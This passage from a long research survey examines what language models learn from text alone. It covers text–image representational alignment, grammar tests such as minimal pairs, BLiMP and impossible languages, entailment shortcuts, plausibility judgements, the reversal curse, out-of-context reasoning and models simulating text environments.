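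Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions improved agreement between text and image models only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail may not fully explain the disagreement. When they compared each model's full set of distances between items, the correlation between text and image models was only 51% to 58% as high as the correlation between image models. Language models agreed closely with one another even on the fine details, so their disagreement with image models isn't just noise.

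Researchers also dispute whether better language models match image models more closely. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off among recent models when they measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) that noisy captions were hiding the trend. The correlation between a model's score on a knowledge test and its match with an image model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clarity seems to matter more than length. The match with an image model did not correlate significantly with performance in mathematics, which depends less on what things look like.

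With better captions, some text and image models shared more than three neighbours in ten, compared with about five in ten for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, as in the original test, so their results do not address the objection about fine detail.

Training only on text may not be what limits the match. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a small text model to give similar vectors to two descriptions of the same scene, without showing it any images. It scored 0.184 on the original Wikipedia test, above the 0.154 of a language model more than 600 times its size. They argue that predicting the next token makes a model encode an author's wording, which has no counterpart in a picture, whereas two independent descriptions have only the scene in common. They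 also proved that, under idealised conditions, models trained this way on text and on images learn the same arrangement of vectors, apart from a rotation. The proof assumes, among other things, that each description fully determines the scene, which real captions do not.

### Why a matching arrangement does not name anything

The rotation matters for what words refer to. If you remove the labels from the circle of months and turn it by one place, every distance stays the same, so you can't tell from the distances which point is January. You also can't tell that the points are months, because the twelve hours on a clock face form the same circle.

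Real arrangements are less symmetrical, and their irregularities can help. Balestriero and LeCun proved that the averages and correlations of unmatched texts and images cannot reveal the rotation between two ideal models, but finer details sometimes can. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a program that was given vectors for words and images, but not told which belonged together. It searched for the pairing that best matched the distances between words to the distances between images, and classified images into ten categories with 51% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. In another experiment, a program given 21 word–image pairs could match two new words to two new images about 80% of the time, and about 90% of the time when given 83 pairs.

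These results are evidence that relations among words place some constraint on what the words name. But researchers had assembled both sets and knew that they covered the same things, whereas a model trained only on text has nothing to compare its arrangement with. Even a perfect pairing would connect words only with an image model's vectors, which have a grounding problem of their own. Ramidi and Scharp also doubt that a shared arrangement would reveal the basic structure of reality, since people on Earth produced all the data and chose what to photograph and describe.

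If Bender and Koller's octopus had seen everything on the island, it might have matched many of the words to objects by comparing similarities among the objects with similarities among the words. It would have had to guess if it had seen only a coconut and a mango.

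## Tests of grammar

The counts that produced maps and calendars ignored word order, which much of grammar depends on. A language model reads words in order, so it could in principle learn more. But for decades, many linguists doubted that any statistical model could learn grammar from text.

### Chomsky's two sentences

In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known argument for this doubt with two sentences:

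- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

In 1957, Noam Chomsky compared two strings of words, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither makes sense, but English speakers recognise the first as grammatical and the second as a jumble. Chomsky assumed that neither had ever occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore treat them as equally "remote" from English, so grammar must be something other than statistics.

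The argument works against a model that scores a sentence by how often it has occurred, since both sentences would score zero. But language models have never worked that way, as *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) points out. They estimate the probability of a new sentence from what it shares with others. For example, adjectives often come before nouns, even if "green" rarely comes before "ideas". In 2000, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tried the two sentences on a simple model trained on newspaper text. It gave the first about 200,000 times the probability of the second, according to *Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

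Pereira's result refutes Chomsky's claim that the two sentences are equally remote from English. But *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that Chomsky chose "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to show that structure is independent of meaning, since it has the same structure as "Fluffy orange cats sleep peacefully". A model could prefer the grammatical sentence just by learning which kinds of word tend to appear next to each other, without tracking the structure of the whole sentence. A better test needs sentences in which relying on neighbouring words gives the wrong answer.

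Chomsky's argument, along with a shortage of computing power and some discouraging results in machine learning, led researchers to write expert knowledge into programs by hand, according to *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*. SHRDLU, with its hand-built grammar and record of blocks, was one such program.

### Comparing two nearly identical sentences

Choosing between "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" is a harder test, because a model that relied on the nearest noun would prefer "is". Linguists call two sentences a minimal pair if they differ in one such detail and only one of them is grammatical. Experimenters compare the probabilities a model gives the two sentences.

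Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical may not show what it has learned about sentence structure. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could not answer, however much it had learned.

Comparing any grammatical sentence with any ungrammatical one would not work either, because probability also depends on what a sentence says. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues worked out why minimal pairs avoid this problem. Suppose a writer wants to express a message m, makes some error with a small probability ε, and has K equally likely errors to choose from. Then

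p(correct sentence) / p(sentence with one error) ≈ [p(m) × (1 − ε)] / [p(m) × ε × (1 − ε) / K] = K / ε

When a grammatical sentence is compared with an ungrammatical version of it, the probability of the message cancels out, but only if both clearly express the same message. If writers make an error in one sentence in 100 and there are 20 equally likely errors, the correct version should be about 2,000 times as probable as each incorrect one, whether the sentences are about moons or shopping.

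Hu and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, if one sentence in a pair was improbable, the other tended to be too, and the difference in their probabilities correlated with how strongly people preferred the grammatical one. Evelina Leivada and colleagues had argued that models don't capture grammaticality because no single probability threshold cleanly separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, whereas people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. If Hu and colleagues are right, even an excellent model of text would lack such a threshold. Minimal pairs can show that a model is sensitive to a particular contrast, but not that it sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical as people do.

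### From one rule to thousands of pairs

In 2016, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested agreement in recurrent networks, the main kind of language model before transformers. Networks trained to predict whether a verb was singular or plural did well, but made more errors when a noun of the other number came between the subject and the verb. Networks trained only to predict the next word made many more errors in these cases. Two years later, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues tested next-word predictors on sentences whose words they had replaced with random ones of the same grammatical type. The sentences were nonsense, like Chomsky's, so neither meaning nor familiar phrases could help much. The networks still usually chose the right form, though less often than in the original sentences.

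In 2020, Alex Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP, a much broader test in English. According to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), it covers 67 grammatical phenomena in 12 categories, with 1,000 minimal pairs per phenomenon. A program generated the pairs, and English speakers checked them.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, found that language models now do very well on BLiMP. Larger models and those trained on more text generally score higher, although models can differ widely on the same phenomenon. The review also warns that an average over 67 phenomena can hide differences in how hard or important they are. Tests in other languages show similar strengths and some persistent weaknesses. *BLiMP-RO* (November 2026) reported high overall accuracy for Romanian models, but continuing difficulty with binding and extraction. Binding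 governs what words such as "herself" can refer to. Extraction places a word far from the verb it belongs with, as with "what" and "bought" in "What did you say that Ann bought?"

This ability does not seem to come from post-training. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) tested 77 open models on 1,761 pairs in Quebec French and found that larger models did better, with diminishing returns. Training models to follow instructions sometimes lowered their accuracy. We would expect these results if models learn grammar mainly by predicting text.

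The leading chatbots can also discuss grammar explicitly, which is a different skill. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe a test in which sceptics asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean a kind of alien or the action of pleasing. Although both are professional linguists, Futrell and Mahowald weren't sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the sceptics had intended, and added that the answer might change if the new verb did not work like the English "please". Futrell and Mahowald don't generally recommend judging models by single prompts, but the example suggests that some of the sceptics' tests were harder than ordinary language use requires.

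### Withholding the decisive examples

A high score on minimal pairs could still come from shallow cues. A large model is trained on so much text that the training data may contain something close to any test sentence, and researchers can't easily check which cues the model learned. They therefore train small models on text that fits two rules equally well, then test them on sentences where the rules give different answers.

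*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer on 50,000 generated sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims", in which the verb agrees with both its subject and the nearest noun. The transformer could have learned to match the verb to either one. In the test, the two nouns differed in number, as in "my zebras by the yak swim", and the transformer chose the form that matched the subject nearly every time. It could also have done this by always matching the verb to the first noun, so the researchers checked every verb in sentences with more than one verb. This rule gets all the verbs right in only 33% of these sentences, and the transformer did much better.

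The training sentences needed to be varied. In the successful experiment, they followed 120 patterns, where a pattern is a sequence of word types such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". With the same number of sentences but only 12 patterns, the transformer chose the right verb about half the time, so it did not consistently follow either rule.

To explain this, Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars by a standard formula from probability theory:

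p(grammar | data) ∝ p(data | grammar) × p(grammar)

The last term is larger for simpler grammars. They wrote one grammar based on phrases, which needed 38 rules to produce 180 patterns, and one based on the nearest noun, which needed 63. On the varied text, the logarithm of the right-hand side was −1,006 for the phrase-based grammar and −1,235 for the nearest-noun grammar, which fitted the text slightly better but was much more complicated. On the text with 12 patterns, a very simple grammar that lets any type of word follow any other scored higher than both. So the transformer learned the phrase-based rule when phrases gave the simplest good explanation of the text. But this is only a correlation across a few cases, and it doesn't show that the network contains such a grammar.

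The researchers also trained models to turn statements into questions. The question for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" A rule that moves the first helping verb to the front would give "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" All the questions in the training data fitted both this rule and the correct one, although the models also practised copying statements like the one about the walrus. Over five training runs, the models chose the right helping verb about 75% of the time on average. Some runs reached 100% and others did much worse.

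Earlier experiments by Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that ordinary networks failed to learn the phrase-based rule for questions. Ahuja and colleagues traced the difference to the training target. McCoy's networks were trained to predict only the question, whereas a language model is trained to predict every word, including those of the original statement. Of the five training targets they compared, predicting every word was the only one that led to the phrase-based rule fairly consistently across tasks. This is evidence against the argument, often made by sceptics, that next-token prediction must make models shallow.

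But a question-forming model still had the shallow rule after it learned the deeper one. By switching off selected attention components in the trained model, the researchers could make it always follow the phrase-based rule or always move the first helping verb. A model can therefore contain both a structural rule and a shortcut, and its answers depend on which has more influence.

### New words and new structures

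Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". People can combine familiar words and rules into sentences they have never heard, an ability called compositional generalisation. To test networks for this ability, researchers use artificial collections of sentences with some combinations deliberately left out.

Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers almost perfectly handle a word as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training, but fail almost completely when the test requires a new structure. For example, the training data may contain phrases nested at most two deep, as in "the cup on the table in the kitchen", while the test contains longer chains. Or descriptions such as "on the table" may be attached only to objects in training, but to subjects in the test.

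Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the tests. In a well-known benchmark, the model has to translate each sentence into a logical notation. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the notation and training sentences contained accidental patterns, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence, and that models learned those instead. When they removed such patterns from the training data but kept the meanings, standard transformers did significantly better on new structures. This weakens the case that transformers can't generalise to new structures, but the models still did not fully succeed, and the original patterns would probably not have misled a person so easily.

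In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated languages, so that it had to work out new rules from a few examples each time. It matched people's accuracy on new instructions and made similar mistakes. Critics replied that it still failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than it had seen in training. This is a failure if the model is expected to apply a rule at any length, but it is less serious if the model is compared with people, who also lose track of deeply nested sentences.

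These experiments may also help explain why Ahuja and colleagues got better results. Their question-forming models had already copied sentences with the unfamiliar structure, so they only had to apply a new operation to them. Large language models are in a similar position, because their training text contains almost every common structure. That makes failures less likely in practice, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a success required generalisation.

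### Languages that people could not learn

In 2023, Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language breaks constraints that all human languages are thought to obey. Its rules might depend on word counts instead of phrases. If models learned such languages just as easily, he argued, they could teach us little about how people learn language.

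In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) compared how easily a small GPT-2 model learns English and altered versions of it, training a new model from scratch on each. Some versions shuffled the words of every sentence at random. Others used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, reversed the sentences, or moved the marker for singular or plural to four words after the verb. They measured learning by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary English was the easiest to learn. The shuffled versions were much harder, but the versions with reversed sentences or displaced markers were only slightly harder.

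Bowers and Mitchell drew the opposite conclusion from the same results in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025). A random shuffle has no order to learn, and a different shuffle for each sentence length is like many languages at once, so any learner would find these versions hard. In their view, the important result is that the model learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

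Tests on more languages gave conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained models on 12 languages and found that all but Italian were easier to learn than every altered version of the same language. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) found that the real language was easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons across nine languages, about the number expected by chance. They had used a different tokenizer, amount of text and training schedule, and acknowledged that these choices might explain the disagreement. They also argued that a finding that depends on such details is a poor guide to human learning.

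*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) extended the comparison to larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each altered version than for the matching version of ordinary English.

| Change to English | GPT-2, 114 million weights | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58% | 22% | 17% |
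| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 2% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages as long as the changes follow a rule. But the Qwen models had been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so they may have learned each altered version as an encoding of languages they had already learned. Most of the drop in the table comes between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model. Making the Qwen model 28 times larger changed the gaps much less, so earlier training may matter more than size.

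A preference for keeping related words close together could explain much of the pattern. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together, whereas shuffling separates them. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) notes that the hardest altered languages are the ones that disrupt these local patterns. The results for the displaced markers are therefore difficult to interpret, because these markers require counting and are also farther from the verb. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, mention new pairs of languages that Tim Hunter designed to take phrase structure into account.

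Futrell and Mahowald argue that a model of language can be useful even if it can also learn other things. They cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an artificial, "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Whichever side is right about human learning, a model that can learn scrambled English may still have learned the grammar of ordinary English.

### What models show about children

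Large models are strong evidence that a learner with no hand-written grammar can learn a great deal of grammar from text. They are much weaker evidence on whether children could do the same. According to the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, the speech children hear is compatible with many grammars, and the right one is not obviously the simplest. Yet children arrive at it without explicit correction, and without making the errors the other grammars would produce. Chomsky concluded that children must be born with constraints specific to language. Questions like the one about the walrus are the standard example, because children may hear too few of them to rule out the simpler rule.

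Results from large models can't refute this argument, because these models are trained on far more words than any child hears. Yang and colleagues estimate that a child hears roughly 10 million words over the first two to five years. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, several hundred thousand times as much.

Models trained on about as much text as a child hears are more informative. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found in 2023 that transformers first trained on speech to children later preferred phrase-based rules, and that this took orders of magnitude less text than training on Wikipedia did. Simple, repetitive speech may therefore be better evidence about grammar than its small quantity suggests. Amy Perfors and colleagues had earlier calculated that an ideal learner would find a phrase-based grammar the best explanation of a collection of speech to children. This challenges the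 premise that the right grammar isn't the simplest, though a child may not be an ideal learner.

*BLiMP-RO* includes small Romanian models trained on text for children and captions from children's videos. Their accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. The models learned some grammar from modest amounts of text, but at that rate further gains would soon require far more language than a child hears.

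Researchers can also build a bias into a model and see whether it helps. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), a model given a preference for language-like structure before its main training learned natural language more easily relative to impossible languages. But Bowers and Mitchell point out that an earlier attempt to give networks linguistic biases did not greatly reduce the amount of text they needed. Futrell and Mahowald think children may well have innate biases, but that these could be mild preferences, some useful for more than language, rather than strict limits on which grammars a child can consider.

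## Tests of implication and plausibility

Choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" requires no information about what keys do. A reader also knows that someone with the keys can probably open the cabinet, and that the cabinet can't open itself. Researchers look for this kind of information in a model by testing whether it responds to what a sentence implies and to whether the event described could happen.

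### Does one sentence follow from another?

An entailment test gives a model two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must label whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is playing an instrument", contradicts "The man is asleep" and leaves open whether the man is famous. In 2015, Samuel Bowman and colleagues released SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 such pairs. To build it, they showed photo captions to paid online workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each type for every caption. A later collection, MultiNLI, covered fiction, speech and other kinds of text. Developers trained models on most of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

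High scores on SNLI and MultiNLI are weak evidence that a model can judge what follows from a premise. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, where guessing would get a third. Workers asked to write a contradiction had often used "nobody" or described someone sleeping, so those words helped the classifier predict the label. A model that sees both sentences may get part of its score from the same words.

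In 2019, Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested whether models use another shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. In the MultiNLI dataset, most pairs with this much overlap happened to be entailments. Models trained on it, including BERT, usually predicted entailment for new pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. They did much better once the researchers added such pairs to the training data, so the networks could learn the distinction.

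In a follow-up, McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen trained BERT 100 times on the same pairs, varying only random details of the training. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But the copies had learned different rules. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

Larger models have a subtler weakness. In 2023, Nick McKenna and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and two other large models were more likely to report an entailment if their training text had probably stated the hypothesis as fact, even when the premise did not support it. Today's leading chatbots easily handle pairs like the doctor and the actor, so the informative tests are now those where the right answer conflicts with what is familiar or likely. Post-training also affects how a chatbot answers,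 so researchers use probabilities to test what prediction alone teaches. The theorem about cooperative speakers likewise concerned the probabilities of an ideal text predictor.

### Laptops that buy teachers

*Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-weight MPT, gave to the two sentences in each of a set of pairs. In 128 pairs, swapping two nouns usually turned a possible event into an impossible one, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129, the swap made the event only unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Both sentences in a pair contain the same words, so a model that tracked only which words go together would have no basis for giving either a higher probability.

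The models scored the possible event higher than the impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs, and the likely event higher than the unlikely one in 74% to 84%. People's average ratings were higher for the possible event in 100% of pairs and for the likely event in 95%. The 100% is partly a result of the design, because the researchers excluded participants who did not rate the possible events at least one point higher than the impossible ones on a seven-point scale. The likely-unlikely pairs are a fairer comparison, and the models scored well below people on them.

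A small recurrent network trained on only a million words scored 80% on the impossible events but did no better than chance on the unlikely ones. Text therefore seems to distinguish possible from impossible events more clearly than likely from unlikely ones, perhaps because almost no one writes about laptops buying things. Larger models did better on the unlikely events. The models also had difficulty with sentences that weren't about two people. They ranked the more plausible sentence higher in 86% to 93% of pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", compared with 99% for people.

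### When association beats possibility

Swapping nouns keeps the words the same, so word association can't mislead a model. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) instead changed one word, so that an impossible ending could fit the topic better than a possible one. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". "Doctor" is a typical ending, "patient" is unusual but fits the topic, and "guest" is unusual and off the topic. "Medication" and "stamp" are both impossible, but "medication" fits the topic. They tested base models from ten families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on just over 150 English sentence pairs per comparison. The table shows the range across models.

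| Possible ending | Impossible ending | How often models gave the possible sentence the higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95% to 100% |
| doctor | medication | 86% to 98% |
| patient | stamp | 87% to 99% |
| patient | medication | 69% to 79% |
| guest | stamp | 68% to 85% |
| guest | medication | 17% to 43% |

In the last comparison, every model usually assigned a higher probability to the impossible sentence. Results in Mandarin were similar, at 22% to 50%. In another English example, models assigned a higher probability to "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "explorer".

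The way a model scores tokens suggests how this happens. In an invented example, "cure" and "disease" raise the score of every medical word by 4 points, while "discovered by the" lowers the score of every lifeless thing by 3. "Medication" then gets 4 − 3 = 1, "guest" gets 0 and "stamp" gets −3. Each extra point multiplies a word's probability by e, so "medication" is 2.7 times as probable as "guest", and "guest" is 20 times as probable as "stamp". The lower score for lifeless things reflects what can discover a cure, but the association with medicine outweighs it. Michaelov and colleagues' statistical analysis supports this explanation. Across the English pairs, models did better when the possible word was more closely related to the topic and worse when the impossible word was, even after allowing for how common and how typical each word was.

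Favouring related words usually works because most sentences stay on one topic, and more training can strengthen this tendency. The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Over the course of training, the largest Pythia model's accuracy on "doctor" against "medication" rose from 43% to 92%, while its accuracy on "guest" against "medication" fell from 46% to 29%. But it has only 12 billion weights, so this is weak evidence about the largest language models.

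### Why a probability is not a verdict

A model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so rare words and extra tokens lower it regardless of what the sentence describes. Kauf and colleagues found that a sentence's score was strongly correlated with the score of its swapped version (0.57 to 0.95, depending on the model and the type of pair). People's ratings of the two versions were not positively correlated. A model's raw score thus depended mostly on which words a sentence contained and less on how plausible it was.

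Comparing similar sentences removes much of this effect, but plausibility tests still depend on what people write about, which is a poor guide to what happens. Hu and colleagues explained that in a grammar test, both sentences express the same message, so its probability cancels out. It doesn't cancel out in a plausibility test because the messages differ. Writers seldom mention common events such as breathing and often describe rare ones such as murder. Hardly anyone would write that either a guest or a medication discovered a cure, so even a perfect predictor of text might not rank the possible event above the impossible one.

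People's expectations can also differ from their judgements. Michaelov and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which participants read about a trip to an art exhibition that involved waiting in a long ___. The natural ending is "line". "Painting" and "toothbrush" are both impossible, and people were equally unlikely to suggest them, yet measurements taken during reading showed that they expected "painting" more than "toothbrush". A base model's probabilities may be closer to these expectations than to considered judgements, so comparing them with people's ratings is somewhat unfair. Kauf and colleagues also looked for plausibility in the models' internal states, which avoids this problem.

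### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

In the tests so far, the relevant sentence is in the model's input. A model might also learn facts that its training text implies but never states. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly the simplest such implication, that if Daphne Barrington is the director of the film *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington.

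The researchers had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, which they paired at random so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data. They trained GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. They also included a third set of facts in both orders, to encourage the model to learn that facts can be reversed. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

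| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training facts put the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher probability after its description than a random name from the training data. Larger models, other training settings and a much larger set of facts did not help. The difficulty was with learning rather than inference, since models such as GPT-4 easily conclude that B is A when the prompt contains "A is B".

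The effect also appears with real facts, but it is milder. When asked to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first. Post-training may also have taught GPT-4 to withhold personal information, but Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

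The training loss may be the cause. When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director", the loss falls if the words after the name become more probable. It doesn't fall if the name becomes more probable after a mention of the film, because the name comes first. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model fails this way. One block of the model's weights stores links from A to B, and another stores links from B to A. Under the theorem's assumptions, training only on forward facts leaves the second block at zero, so the model scores the right answer to a reversed question no higher than the wrong ones.

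If the training target causes the reversal curse, changing it should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. It also explains that training on most of the internet doesn't solve the problem because most facts appear rarely, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

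These remedies may not make a model store each fact once, in a form it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two of the remedies and found that both work only if training makes the model predict A as well as B. The models seemed to store the two directions more like separate entries than one shared fact.

### Naming a city from its distances

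In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) found that models can sometimes learn a fact that no training example states. They gave five real cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between them and known cities. One example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

That distance places City 50337 somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney. A distance from another city gives a second circle, which can cross the first at two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is correct. The model received the training examples separately, so it never had three distances at once. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not simply pick a nearby city. They also added small errors to the distances so that they would not match memorised figures.

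After training on 25,225 examples, about 5,000 per city, the models predicted new distances with an average error of 283 km. When asked to name the city behind a code such as "City 50337", they were right 56% of the time on average across the five cities. When the alternatives were dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct local food a probability of 57%. The prompts contained no distances, and the models did not write out any reasoning. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been trained on them worked much worse, so the trained models had probably identified the cities during training.

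Other tasks had similar results. Models trained on individual input-output pairs from a simple function, such as adding 14, could often write its definition, although the function's name was a string of random letters. Models trained on the flips of a biased coin could tell, to some extent, whether it landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, a distinction that requires evidence from more than a hundred flips. But the models failed on some of the more complicated functions and were poor at identifying a mixture of two functions, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers compared them.

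Jan Betley and colleagues extended this work to models' own behaviour in 2025. After they trained a model to choose risky options in economic decisions, it described itself as a risk-taker, although no training example had described it that way.

### How both findings can be true

Both experiments test whether a model learns an unstated consequence of its training text, but learning the consequence helps with the training task in only one of them. GPT-3.5 already contained a lot of information about Paris, including its distances from other cities. If training makes the model treat "City 50337" like "Paris", thousands of predictions improve, and the model can also answer questions about the city's country and food. In the other experiment, making "Daphne Barrington" more probable after a mention of her film improves no training predictions.

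A later paper by Atticus Wang and colleagues, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), supports this account. They found that in many experiments of this kind, training mostly added a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal states, which pushed them towards a concept the model already had. With an invented film director, the model has no existing concept for training to push its states towards.

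Treutlein and colleagues discuss a result that seems to contradict the reversal curse directly. Their models could work out a function's input from its output, although they had only predicted outputs from inputs before. The researchers suggest that the models could already undo simple operations such as adding 14, whereas the link between an invented name and an invented film is arbitrary. The models also had some success at giving the name assigned to a particular function, which this explanation accounts for less well.

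A model's ability to answer a question doesn't show that it has stored the answer in a form it can use for other questions. It is equally risky to assume that a model lacks information because no one wrote it down.

### Predicting what happens next

Much of what text describes changes, unlike the identity of a city. If someone puts an apple in a drawer and closes it, a reader should expect the apple to be there when the drawer is opened again. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, trained language models to simulate changing environments that exist only as text. Given the history so far and an action, such as opening a drawer, the model predicts the text that the environment will return.

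The researchers recorded tens of thousands of GPT-4o runs in each of four environments and took 160,000 single exchanges with software tools from a public dataset. They trained base versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on this data. The first results column below shows how often Qwen's prediction exactly matched the real response. To test longer runs, the researchers had other models act as agents inside the simulation, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the agents' success rate in these replays divided by their success rate when they act directly in the real environment.

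| Environment | Exact predictions of the next response | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 48.9% | single-step only |

Small errors could easily have built up. At 98.6% accuracy per step, about half of all 50-step runs would contain at least one error if errors were independent. The high ratio for SciWorld suggests that many errors didn't affect whether the agent succeeded. In TextWorld, exact matching is too strict because the same situation can have several correct descriptions. The ratio is also limited because it compares overall success rates, which doesn't show whether agents succeeded at the same tasks.

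The simulation failed mainly where the history did not determine the next response. For example, no model can work out from a search query exactly which products a shop will list. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o in WebShop rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulation also did worse with weaker agents, because they did things that GPT-4o rarely did in the training data. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, Li and colleagues raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.81 by training on recordings of several agents.

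The ALFWorld model also worked well with new layouts and new types of room, so it had not just memorised the rooms in its training data. But unlike an ordinary language model, it was trained on actions and their results, and it began each run with a full description of the room, including the contents of drawers that an agent would have to open. Models without this training did less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 65% of ALFWorld responses exactly without examples and 77% with three, though part of that gap may come from not knowing the environment's exact wording. The results are good evidence that a language model can learn to track a changing situation through text, but weaker evidence that ordinary pretraining teaches it to.

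### Familiar problems, slightly changed

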